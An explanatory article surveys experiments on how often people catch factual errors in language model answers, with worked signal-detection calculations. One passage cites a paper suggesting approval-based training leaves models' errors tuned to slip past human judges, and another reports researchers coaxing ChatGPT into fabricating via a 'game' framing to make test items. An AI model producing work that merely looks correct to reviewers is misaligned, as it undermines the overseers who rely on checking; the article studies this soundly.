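# How often people detect factual errors in language model outputs: the experimental evidence

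## Factual errors in model answers and the people who check them

Language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to a written request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on them, as do tools that summarise documents, draft letters or answer questions about a firm's records. Some of the text these programs produce is false. Organisations that use these tools commonly have an employee read the output before anyone acts on it, and researchers have run experiments to measure how many false statements these readers catch.

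A factual error is a statement in a model's answer that is false or that contradicts the source on which the answer is supposedly based. Computer scientists often use the looser word "hallucination". *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to fluent output that is incorrect, unsupported or unfaithful to the material in the request. A true but unsupported statement can therefore be a hallucination without being a factual error.

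In an invented example, a property manager asks a model to summarize a twelve-page lease. The summary includes the sentence "The tenant may end the lease early by giving three months' notice in writing," but the lease requires six months' notice. Changing "three" to "six" would make the sentence true without altering its grammar or assured tone, so a reader who has only the summary cannot tell that it is wrong.

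### Why a false statement reads like a true one

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text by having it predict the next fragment of each passage. The model answers questions in much the same way, by computing which fragments are likely to come next, adding one, and repeating. This procedure produces both true and false sentences. If thousands of training documents contain a fact, the most likely continuation is usually correct. For the birthday of a minor official, dozens of dates fit the sentence about equally well, and the model produces one of them.

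Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary statistical pressure in training produces false statements wherever a model cannot tell incorrect statements from facts. They say the problem persists because of how developers test models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. Developers who tune their models for such tests end up with models that guess. Human raters also encourage guessing, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and developers use their preferences in later training.

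Models sometimes answer a question incorrectly even when they can state the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. In their example, a model asked whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity may still answer "Einstein", because the name and the theory occur together so often in training text. Across 2,925 questions and eight model set-ups, with web search switched off, error rates in one version of the test ran from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the wrong answers came from models that had answered correctly when the researchers asked about the same facts one at a time. The questions were designed to mislead, so these rates don't indicate how often models make errors in everyday use. They do show that a correct answer to one question is weak evidence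 that the model will apply the same fact correctly in the next.

### How often current models err

A much-repeated figure is 45%. It comes from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union, the association of public broadcasters, ran with its British member. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on five criteria:

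- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes;
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims;
- the separation of opinion from fact;
- editorialising, where the assistant adds a point of view that the cited source does not contain;
- context, meaning whether a non-expert gets enough of it to understand the answer.

On each criterion, a journalist could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The 45% is the share of answers with at least one significant issue of any kind, so it could include an answer that had every fact right but no link to a source. Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31% of answers. Futurism misread the 45% figure when it wrote that chatbots "gave wrong answers" 45 percent of the time.

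The study found significant inaccuracies, including altered or invented quotes, in 20% of answers. Its rating tables for the general accuracy question add up to 464 answers (17%) with significant inaccuracies, another 840 (31%) with minor ones, and 1,364 (50%) with none. Nearly half of the answers therefore contained some factual error.

The organisers hid the assistants' names from the raters, and project teams rechecked every significant issue that a journalist had flagged. Errors that the journalists missed were less likely to be found, so these counts may somewhat understate the true rate. The rate also varies by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

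Newer models do better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of the company's own measurements on real use of ChatGPT, shows that 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The rate was 11.6% for one successor, gpt-5-main, and 4.8% for another, gpt-5-thinking, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The free ChatGPT that the broadcasters tested ran on GPT-4o, and their journalists found significant inaccuracies in 19.9% of its answers (135 of 678). The two GPT-4o figures may be close by chance, since the questions and the grading differed, but the match makes "about one in five" more believable for that generation.

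Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, fall in the same range. For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested them on 4,326 searches. The Star republished the Times article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi found that 85% of the answers were accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google changed the model. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble what people really search for. Oumi also used AI to grade the answers, and that grader can be wrong too.

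OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors for the company's September 2026 model than for the one before it. OpenAI measured this on conversations in which users had already flagged a mistake, and warns against treating the results as error rates for ordinary use. Taken together, the numbers in this section suggest that the better systems of late 2025 and early 2026 made a serious error in between one in twenty and one in eight answers, and more often on hard or fast-moving subjects.

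### The reviewer after the model

Better models will not eliminate factual errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. An organisation that produces thousands of answers a week will get some wrong, and usually cannot tell in advance which ones. Human reviewers are there partly to catch these errors and partly to answer for the result. A physician signs the clinical note and a lawyer signs the court filing, so there is a person to hold responsible if either document contains a false statement.

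The same reasons apply more strongly to armed forces, because a wrong grid reference in an intelligence summary can get people killed and commanders are legally responsible for the force they order. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The directive concerns weapons, but for similar reasons an officer checks a model's summary of reports before the commander reads it.

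A reviewer who signs off on a model's answers is accountable for them, but reduces the number of errors that get through only by detecting them. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60 of the wrong ones. The other 40 go out under the reviewer's name. The experiments aim to measure the detection rate, the share of wrong answers that people flag or fix, which is 60% in this example.

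A reviewer may already know whether a statement is true, reason it out, look it up, or trust the model. The EBU and BBC recorded a case in which ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Readers who followed the news would have recognized the error. Copilot's answer also included the date of Francis's death, so even readers who had missed the news could infer that something was wrong. ChatGPT's answer contained no such clue, so those readers would have had to look it up to find the error. One of the two links ChatGPT supplied led to an irrelevant Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster.

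Looking things up is the surest of the four methods, but it takes by far the most time. Feedback from the broadcasters' journalists suggested that fully checking a single answer could take several hours. The sources attached to an answer may not help much. In The Star's account of the Google test, 56% of the correct answers in February 2026 linked to pages that did not fully support them, up from 37% in October. Few people seem to check the sources. In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, as described in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to original sources. That share covers all respondents in 27 markets, many of whom hardly use chatbots for news, so it probably understates checking among regular users.

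Trusting the model takes no effort, and it usually works when nine answers in ten are right. People trusted machines this way long before language models. In the 1990s, psychologists including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots using automated cockpit aids and described *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice instead of checking for oneself. *Overreliance* comes from the same field, where researchers used it for operators who depended on automation in situations it could not handle. With language models, it means adopting a model's answer when it is wrong. Automation bias is a tendency that can lead to overreliance, but overreliance can also occur without it. For example, a reviewer may check the lease summary carefully but misread the clause and accept an incorrect sentence.

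### How experimenters obtain and use wrong answers

To measure detection, an experimenter needs wrong answers whose errors are known. Ordinary model output contains too few of them. At an error rate of 5%, a participant who reads twenty answers sees one wrong answer on average, which is not nearly enough to measure how well that person detects errors.

Many experimenters therefore put errors into the answers themselves, which are called *planted errors*. They take a correct summary of the lease and change "six" to "three", so they know exactly where the error is and how many there are. This makes the test less realistic. How hard a planted error is to spot depends on how the experimenter happened to write it, and a participant who sees errors in half of the answers may grow more suspicious than a reviewer at work, who sees them in one of ten or twenty.

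A *natural error* is one that the model made unprompted and that the experimenters identified later. Natural errors have the same form and context as the errors real reviewers face, but the answer key contains only those that the experimenters or their experts found. An incomplete key can also distort the results of a study with planted errors. If the model's text already contained a natural error that the experimenters missed, a participant who correctly marks it is scored as raising a false alarm.

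Experiments also differ in the task they give participants. In a *judging* task, participants see an answer and decide whether it is correct, as the broadcasters' journalists did. They know from the instructions that some answers may be wrong, and checking is their only job. In a *using* task, participants have something else to do and can use the model's answer as help. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania, whose experiments Futurism summarised, gave people reasoning and knowledge questions to answer and let them choose whether to consult ChatGPT. When ChatGPT's answer was wrong, the researchers could count how often people who had consulted it adopted that answer and how often they gave a different one.

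Counts of this second sort measure detection only indirectly. A participant who gives a different answer may have spotted the model's error, or may have worked the problem out alone and paid the model little attention. Another may doubt the model's answer but adopt it anyway for lack of a better one. Reviewers in an office or a headquarters combine both tasks, because their employer has told them to check the model's answers, but they also have other work that can't proceed until they approve the answer in front of them.

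## How detection rates are calculated

Each trial of a judging task has four possible outcomes. A participant who sees a wrong answer either marks it as wrong, which is a hit, or accepts it, which is a miss. A participant who sees a correct answer either accepts it or marks it as wrong, which is a false alarm. Researchers turn the counts into two rates:

- the detection rate, H, which is the number of hits divided by the number of wrong answers shown;
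- the false alarm rate, F, which is the number of false alarms divided by the number of correct answers shown.

Suppose a reader checks 40 lease summaries, 20 of which contain a planted error. The reader marks 12 of the 20 incorrect summaries as wrong, and 3 of the 20 correct ones. The hit rate (H) is 12/20, or 60%, and the false alarm rate (F) is 3/20, or 15%.

The detection rate (H) is easy to misread without the false-alarm rate (F), which is the share of correct outputs marked as wrong. Someone who marks all 40 summaries as wrong has an H of 100%, even if they read none of them, but their F is also 100%. An experiment that shows people only wrong answers can't measure F, so its results can't distinguish this person from an excellent reader. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, says that researchers still make this mistake surprisingly often.

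Overall accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, can also mislead. Wixted imagines two people trying to pick out faces they have seen before from an equal number of new ones. Person A says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, so A is right 84% of the time. Person B says "old" to 98% of the old faces but also to half of the new ones, so B is right 74% of the time. By Wixted's calculation their memories are equally good, and B scores lower only because B is readier to say "old".

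### Sensitivity and response bias

The calculation comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people perceive faint sights and sounds. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in lie detection, jury decisions and factory inspection. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

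Signal detection theory, applied to model answers, assumes that each answer arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but some may look ordinary, and a correct answer may arouse suspicion because it contains a surprising number. The reader marks an answer as wrong when suspicion passes a threshold. A wary reader has a low threshold, and so catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. To catch more errors without more false alarms, a reader has to get better at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

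Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures that ability. It is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong answers arouse and the average that correct answers arouse. Nobody can observe suspicion directly, so researchers infer the distance from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. For example, z(0.84) is about 1 because about 84% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle. Similarly, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.98) is about 2. In Excel the function is NORM.S.INV.

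Person A therefore has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2, and Person B has 2 − 0 = 2. The lease reader, with H at 60% and F at 15%, has a d′ of about 1.3. A d′ of 0 means the reader marks correct answers as wrong just as often as incorrect ones, and so cannot tell them apart.

Response bias, c, describes where the threshold lies:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

If c is 0, the threshold is midway between the two averages. A positive c means the reader tends to accept answers, whether right or wrong, and a negative c means the reader tends to reject them. The lease reader's c is about 0.4, so this reader leans towards accepting.

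Raising a low detection rate requires knowing whether the cause is response bias, such as a reluctance to object, or difficulty telling wrong answers from correct ones. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing faults. Similarly, if office reviewers catch fewer errors in the afternoon and also raise fewer false alarms, they have probably become more reluctant to object. If their false alarms hold steady or rise, they are getting worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

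The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve for both wrong and correct answers, with the same spread for each. If the spreads differ, d′ changes with the reader's bias. Experimenters cannot detect this from simple right-or-wrong judgements, so they need graded ratings to check for it.

A person who catches all the wrong answers or none of them has no finite d′, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This is likely to happen to somebody in a small experiment where each person sees only seven wrong answers. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total number of wrong answers and of correct answers. A reader who catches all seven wrong answers and raises no false alarms on eight correct ones then has an H of 7.5/8, an F of 0.5/9 and a d′ of about 3.1.

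### A worked example: short, medium and long answers

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to apply the formulas to real data. The team, from the software company SAP, recruited 24 professionals aged 24 to 65 from fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration, and paid them $70 an hour. Each participant judged 15 answers that GPT-5 wrote in August 2025. The questions came from a modified version of the Watson–Glaser critical thinking test, which many employers give to job applicants.

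Eight of the answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the reasoning intact but planted a wrong yes-or-no conclusion. One question, for example, quotes a passage that calls freedom of speech an important right in modern society, and asks whether the passage depends on the assumption that free speech has not always been important to democracy. GPT-5 reasoned that the passage concerns only the present, and correctly answered no. To plant an error in an answer like this, the researchers would keep the reasoning and change the conclusion to "yes".

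For each answer, participants replied to the question "Is the LLM's response correct?" and briefly explained their judgement. They did not have to solve the problem themselves. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers afterwards divided them by length into short, medium and long thirds.

The first two columns of figures below are Friedman and colleagues' estimates, with 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) in brackets. The other three columns come from applying the formulas above to these estimates.

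| Length of answer | Wrong answers detected (H) | Correct answers accepted | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | 28.5% | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 18.9% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Long | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) | 20.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

For medium-length answers, z(0.542) is 0.11 and z(0.189) is −0.88, so d′ is 0.99.

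The short answers show most clearly why F matters. Participants detected about 25% of the errors, but they also marked 28.5% of the correct short answers as wrong, so their objections were unrelated to whether the answer was right. The d′ of −0.1, taken literally, means they did slightly worse than chance. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to sampling error or to participants mixing up the two responses, but a value this close to zero needs no special explanation.

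All three values of c are positive, so participants leaned towards accepting at every length. Friedman and colleagues describe the same tendency. Their clearest result is that people judged more accurately when the model was right than when it was wrong, as happens when readers lean towards accepting.

The researchers also suggest that medium length may be best for catching errors, but the evidence is weak. The confidence intervals for H overlap, and the seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, an average of only two or three per length. Each answer belonged to a different question, so the medium ones may have contained mistakes that were easier to spot. Longer answers also took longer to read, and the researchers did not separate the effect of reading time from that of length. Their statistical model accounted for differences in difficulty between questions but not for differences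 between participants, so the intervals may be too narrow.

The values of d′ are just as uncertain. For medium answers, d′ is about 0.2 if we combine the worst ends of the two intervals and about 1.7 if we combine the best ends. For short answers, the same crude method gives −1.1 to 0.8. Pooled rates can also misrepresent individuals if some are wary and others trusting. I would therefore treat the three rows as an illustration of the arithmetic and as fair evidence that these professionals missed many errors, but not as a guide to how long an answer should be.

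### The base rate and false trust

H and F measure how a reader judges wrong answers and correct ones. An employer usually wants to know how many of the answers the reader approved are wrong. That also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all answers shown that are wrong. The table below applies the medium-length rates from Friedman and colleagues to 1,000 answers, first with half of them wrong and then with 5% wrong.

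| | 50% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the reader marks as wrong | 271 | 27 |
| Wrong answers that the reader accepts | 229 | 23 |
| Correct answers that the reader marks as wrong | 95 | 180 |
| Correct answers that the reader accepts | 405 | 770 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 36% | 3% |
| Share of alarms that are justified | 74% | 13% |

The reader is equally good at telling wrong answers from correct ones in both columns. At a base rate of 50%, 229 of the 634 accepted answers are wrong, compared with 23 of 793 at 5%. At the lower rate, however, only 27 of the reader's 207 alarms are justified, so a colleague who follows up each alarm will find nothing wrong about six times out of seven. If one answer in eight is wrong, about 7% of the accepted answers are wrong and 29% of the alarms are justified.

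The share of accepted answers that are wrong goes by the name *false trust* in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. With b as the base rate, it follows from H and F:

false trust = b(1 − H) ÷ [b(1 − H) + (1 − b)(1 − F)]

The numerator is the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted. The denominator adds the share that are correct and accepted. For a reader who accepts everything, H and F are both 0, so false trust equals the base rate. Compared with that reader, the reader in the table lowers the share of wrong answers among those accepted from 50% to 36% in one case and from 5% to 3% in the other.

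Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of the answers in their experiment wrong. If the model had been right nearly every time, false trust would have been low even for people who accepted everything, and the experiment could not have shown whether anyone was evaluating the answers. This is a good reason to use a high error rate in an experiment, but the resulting false trust is not a forecast for an office where 5% of the answers are wrong.

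A reader can bring false trust down to zero by accepting only the one answer they are certain of, while rejecting nearly all of the model's correct answers. (If a reader accepts nothing, the formula divides by zero.) False trust therefore has to be read together with F, just as H does.

The table also keeps H and F constant as the base rate changes, but in practice they may vary. A reviewer who learns that most alarms are false may start flagging only very clear errors, which would lower both F and H. A detection rate measured with half of the answers wrong may therefore be too high for ordinary work, even if the reviewer is just as able to tell wrong answers from correct ones.

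### What counts as detecting an error

Two experiments can report different detection rates because the researchers counted different things or gave participants different instructions. Friedman and colleagues asked participants whether each answer was correct, which is a strong hint to look for mistakes. In a task where participants use the answers, they get no such question and may never think to check. A warning that some answers are wrong can also lower a reader's threshold for marking an answer as an error, which raises the hit rate (H) without improving the reader's ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones (d′).

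The detection rate also depends on whether researchers count errors or answers. Suppose an answer contains three errors and a reader has a 40% chance of noticing each, independently of the others. The detection rate is 40% per error but 78% per answer, because noticing one error is enough for the reader to mark the whole answer as wrong. The rate per answer also includes readers who mark a wrong answer as wrong for a mistaken reason, such as one who disputes the correct rent in the lease summary but misses the incorrect notice period. Researchers can identify these cases by asking readers what they think the error is.

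When participants respond on a scale, researchers have to choose which responses count as detections. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a study in which experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, some with planted errors, and scored their agreement with each rating. Scores of 2 or lower counted as detections. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. A looser cut-off would have raised both rates. The experts' H is ten points below the 54% for medium-length answers in the SAP experiment, but their d′ works out at 1.1 against 1.0, because they raised fewer false alarms.

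People can also notice an error without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* could revise their own ratings of the videos after seeing the AI's. They changed 21% of their ratings where the AI's contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. These revisions alone give little sign that the experts could tell incorrect AI ratings from correct ones. But an expert who spots a bad AI rating may sensibly leave their own unchanged, so a lack of revision doesn't show that they missed the error.

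Correcting an error takes more than noticing it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a lead AI agent and several sub-agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the sub-agents' errors, but made only one fix across all three experiments, to the software that connected the agents to the X-ray equipment. A count of only the errors that the person corrected would therefore have been close to zero.

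In the same study, the result depends on the denominator. The share of all corrections that began with the person catching somebody else's error was 18%, 8% and 18% across the three experiments. By this count, the person contributed as much in the first experiment as in the third. Measured against the sub-agents' errors alone, the person's rate was twice as high in the third experiment as in the first. Both counts are legitimate, but the first also depends on how many errors the agents caught. If they had caught fewer, the person's share would have risen without any improvement in the person's checking.

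The rates for using tasks also depend on whom researchers count. Researchers often report a *follow rate*, the share of trials in which a participant who has seen the model's answer adopts it, and an *override rate*, the share in which the participant gives a different one. Shaw and Nave let people choose whether to consult ChatGPT, so their follow rates cover only the trials in which people did. Those people may have been less sure of the answer, or more trusting, than those who didn't. Suppose 100 people face a question that the model gets wrong, 50 of them consult it, and 40 adopt its answer. The follow rate is 80%, but only 40% of the whole group adopted the error. The 80% figure is more relevant to an employer whose staff see a model's draft whether or not they ask for it, though staff who have no choice may behave differently from people who chose to ask.

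### What planted and natural errors distort

Detection rates depend heavily on which errors researchers plant. In *EduPanel*, the experts caught 29% of the errors that moved a rating by two points, 41% of those that moved it by three and 55% of those that moved it by four. The same experts' overall detection rate could therefore have been 29% or 55%, depending on whether the researchers had planted only two-point or only four-point errors.

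Planted errors can also leave traces that natural errors would not. Because Friedman and colleagues changed only the conclusion, each wrong answer contradicted its own reasoning. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". When a model makes an error on its own, its reasoning will often support the wrong conclusion, so the reader has no such contradiction to find. The SAP participants may therefore have had an easier task than a reviewer at work, but at every length they still missed nearly half of the errors or more.

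*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which discusses handing AI safety research to AI systems, gives two further reasons to expect natural errors to be harder to detect than planted ones. Models work differently from people and so may make mistakes that people are not used to looking for. Developers also train models on human approval, which rewards work that looks correct to a human judge. If so, the errors that remain in a model's output will tend to be ones that human judges overlook, and experiments with planted errors will overstate how well people detect errors. The paper reports no experiment that compares the two kinds of error, and planted errors can also be the harder ones to detect. The planted change in the lease summary leaves no clue, for example, whereas Copilot's wrong answer about the pope included the date of his death.

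Natural errors don't have these artificial traces, but experimenters have to find them first, which is difficult. For example, *To Err Is Human* (2025) tests an AI program that looks for mistakes in published research papers. The program flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers. Researchers checked each one and confirmed 263 (83.2%). This measured how often the program's flags were correct, but not how many mistakes it missed, because nobody had a complete list of the mistakes in those papers. To measure that, the researchers planted 90 mistakes, and the program found 60% of them.

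The same problem arises in experiments on human readers. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 natural errors and the experts who prepare the key find 80 of them. A reader who catches 48 of those 80 has a recorded detection rate of 60%. If the reader also misses the 20 errors that the experts missed, which is likely when those are the hardest to find, the true rate is 48%. An incomplete key therefore usually makes H too high, and sometimes F as well.

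Using questions with known answers avoids part of this difficulty. Palod and colleagues took problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and selected some that the model had answered correctly and some that it had answered wrongly, so the errors were the model's own and the researchers knew which answers contained them. But this works only for questions with a single checkable answer, and much of what reviewers read at work, such as a summary of a long report, has no answer key.

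## Detection rates when people are asked to judge an answer

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the errors they planted, showing people correct, slightly false and wildly false answers to the same 54 questions.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test set built around popular misconceptions, and the researchers left out polarizing or obscure topics such as politics and trivia. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a short correct answer to each question, and the researchers checked it against other sources. ChatGPT had been trained not to fabricate, so to get false versions they told it that it was playing a game it could win by proving that it could make things up. For example, the correct answer about Napoleon gives his height as 5 feet 6.5 inches (1.69 metres), the version with a minor error gives 5 feet 4 inches, and the version with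 a major error gives 7 feet 2 inches.

The researchers recruited 419 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each participant rated 18 answers, six of each kind, so two thirds of the answers were false. Nobody saw the same question twice, but across the group every question appeared in all three versions. Differences between the questions therefore can't explain the results, although they could in Friedman and colleagues' comparison of short, medium and long answers.

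Participants rated each answer from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"), with 3 meaning "unsure". Nahar and colleagues counted a rating of 1 or 2 on a false answer as a detection. About half the participants saw a warning label with every answer. In the table below, the shares of genuine answers marked inaccurate and of false answers accepted were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

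| Answer | Warning label | Marked inaccurate | Unsure | Accepted | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | No | 9% | 19% | 72% | 3.98 |
| Genuine | Yes | 8% | 20% | 72% | 4.00 |
| Minor error | No | 25% | 25% | 50% | 3.29 |
| Minor error | Yes | 32% | 22% | 46% | 3.13 |
| Major error | No | 48% | 24% | 27% | 2.56 |
| Major error | Yes | 57% | 20% | 23% | 2.30 |

### Small errors and large ones

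Without the label, participants detected 25% of minor errors and 48% of major ones. The same people judged both kinds, so the 23-point gap comes from the size of the error. They accepted half of the answers with minor errors.

Nahar and colleagues describe these rates as near or below chance, which they put at 40% because two of the five points on the scale count as a detection. That comparison understates how well participants did, because someone who picked points at random would also mark 40% of the genuine answers as inaccurate, and these participants marked only 9% of them. For minor errors, a hit rate (H) of 25% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 9% give a d′ of 0.7. For major errors, d′ is 1.3. Participants could tell false answers from true ones to some extent, but they were reluctant to call anything inaccurate.

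The rating scale probably lowered the detection rate for minor errors too. A 4 meant "somewhat accurate", which fairly describes an answer of two or three sentences with one altered detail. A participant who noticed the detail and chose 4 counts as having missed it. The ratings alone don't show how often this happened.

When asked afterwards why they had judged answers to be false, 71% of participants mentioned claims they could not verify, 58% mentioned logical errors and 58% mentioned a lack of common sense. Common sense is enough to reject a claim that Napoleon was 7 feet 2 inches tall, but not a claim that he was 5 feet 4 inches, which also fits the popular belief that he was short.

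In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and more than half of those said they had recognized them by their poor content. These self-reports cover only the errors that people noticed. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

### What the warning changed

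The label read "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", which closely follows ChatGPT's notice at the time. If the label had only made people more willing to object, they would also have marked more genuine answers as inaccurate.

With the label, detection rose by 6 points for minor errors and 9 for major ones, while the false alarm rate stayed at 8% to 9%. Average ratings for both kinds of false answer were also lower with the label, and the difference for genuine answers was well within what chance would produce. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from 0.7 to 0.9 for minor errors and from 1.3 to 1.6 for major ones.

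The gain is smaller if "unsure" also counts as a rejection, with the label raising d′ by only about 0.1 for each kind of error. Some of the improvement therefore came from people answering "inaccurate" when they would otherwise have answered "unsure".

The label's effect was modest by either measure. Participants who saw it still accepted 46% of the answers with minor errors and 23% of those with major ones. Of the answers they accepted, 49% were false, compared with 52% in the group without the label. The label also made people click "dislike" on false answers more often, but it had no clear effect on how often they clicked "like" or "share".

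The researchers report telling participants that the texts were machine-generated and could include hallucinations. If they did so before the task, the comparison group had also been warned, and the experiment measured only the added effect of a repeated reminder. The participants were also fairly well educated and used to computers. Nahar and colleagues point out that extra motivation helps only people who know enough to recognize the error, so the label might help the general public less.

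### Judging with search results at hand

None of the tasks above required participants to look anything up. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, tested whether search results help. They recruited 15 people aged 22 to 27 at their own university, the Stevens Institute of Technology, most with a background in computing. They turned a standard 30-item quiz on Alzheimer's disease into yes-or-no questions for ChatGPT, again using GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's answers were right on 28 questions and wrong on two. Huang and Hong call the two errors intentional but also discuss them as ChatGPT's own mistakes, so it is unclear whether they were planted.

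Participants first judged all 30 answers from what they already knew, choosing "correct", "incorrect" or "I'm not sure". They then judged the same answers with ten Google results beside each one, and could open any of the links. Huang and Hong counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection.

| | Without search results | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 28) | 19.6 (70%) | 21.7 (77%) |
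| Wrong answers rejected (of 2) | 1.0 (50%) | 0.5 (27%) |
| All judgements that were right | 69% | 74% |
| Average time per answer | 39 seconds | 82 seconds |

Participants took twice as long with the search results and were right more often overall, but they rejected about half as many of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy doesn't show this drop because 28 of the 30 answers were correct, so accepting every answer would have scored 93%.

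False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, is a better measure of what the checking achieved. It was about 5% without search results and 6.4% with them, close to the 6.7% that would have resulted from accepting every answer.

Huang and Hong write in their introduction that participants identified about 70% of the incorrect responses, but in their results 70% is the share of *correct* answers that participants accepted. The detection rate without search results was 50%, or 15 of 30 judgements, and most of these detections were apparently "I'm not sure" responses. Only three of the 15 participants marked as incorrect ChatGPT's claim that people have, in rare cases, recovered from Alzheimer's, and none marked as incorrect its claim that tremor is common in the disease. The other 12 detections must therefore have been "I'm not sure".

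The answer about tremor suggests how a search can mislead. The results listed tremor as a symptom of Parkinson's disease but included no explicit statement that it is uncommon in Alzheimer's. A reader who skims a page that mentions tremor and brain disease together may take it as confirmation. Rejecting the answer requires noticing that the page is about a different illness, which only three participants did.

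Two wrong answers are too few to establish a general rule, and the fall in detection narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). All participants also saw the search results in the second phase, after they had already judged the same answers once. Familiarity could have made the answers more believable, and no group judged them twice without search results. The experiment does show that putting search results beside an answer doesn't guarantee that people will catch more errors.

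### Programmers who could run the code

Programmers can test an answer as well as read about it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The model was again GPT-3.5, and the researchers found errors in 52% of its answers. Because these errors occurred naturally, they had to build the answer key themselves. This took about 216 hours, or 25 minutes per answer, including time spent labelling the answers for wordiness and completeness.

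The judging task used eight of the questions, chosen at random, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. The 12 participants were 11 students and one software engineer, with three to eight years of programming experience. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human answer from Stack Overflow, in random order and the same format, and rated the correctness of both. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the question.

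Participants identified 61% of the incorrect answers. Ten of the 12 said they had looked for flaws in the reasoning, seven had searched for terms they didn't know, and four had compared the two answers. All 12 had copied code from at least one answer and tested it on their own computers.

The 61% is based on very few judgements. Participants had 20 minutes in total and got through about five questions each, which produced 56 ratings of ChatGPT's answers. If they skipped questions evenly, only about 35 of those ratings were of wrong answers. Kabir and colleagues don't report how often participants judged ChatGPT's correct answers to be wrong. But participants rated the human answers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness on average, compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's, so they weren't simply rejecting everything.

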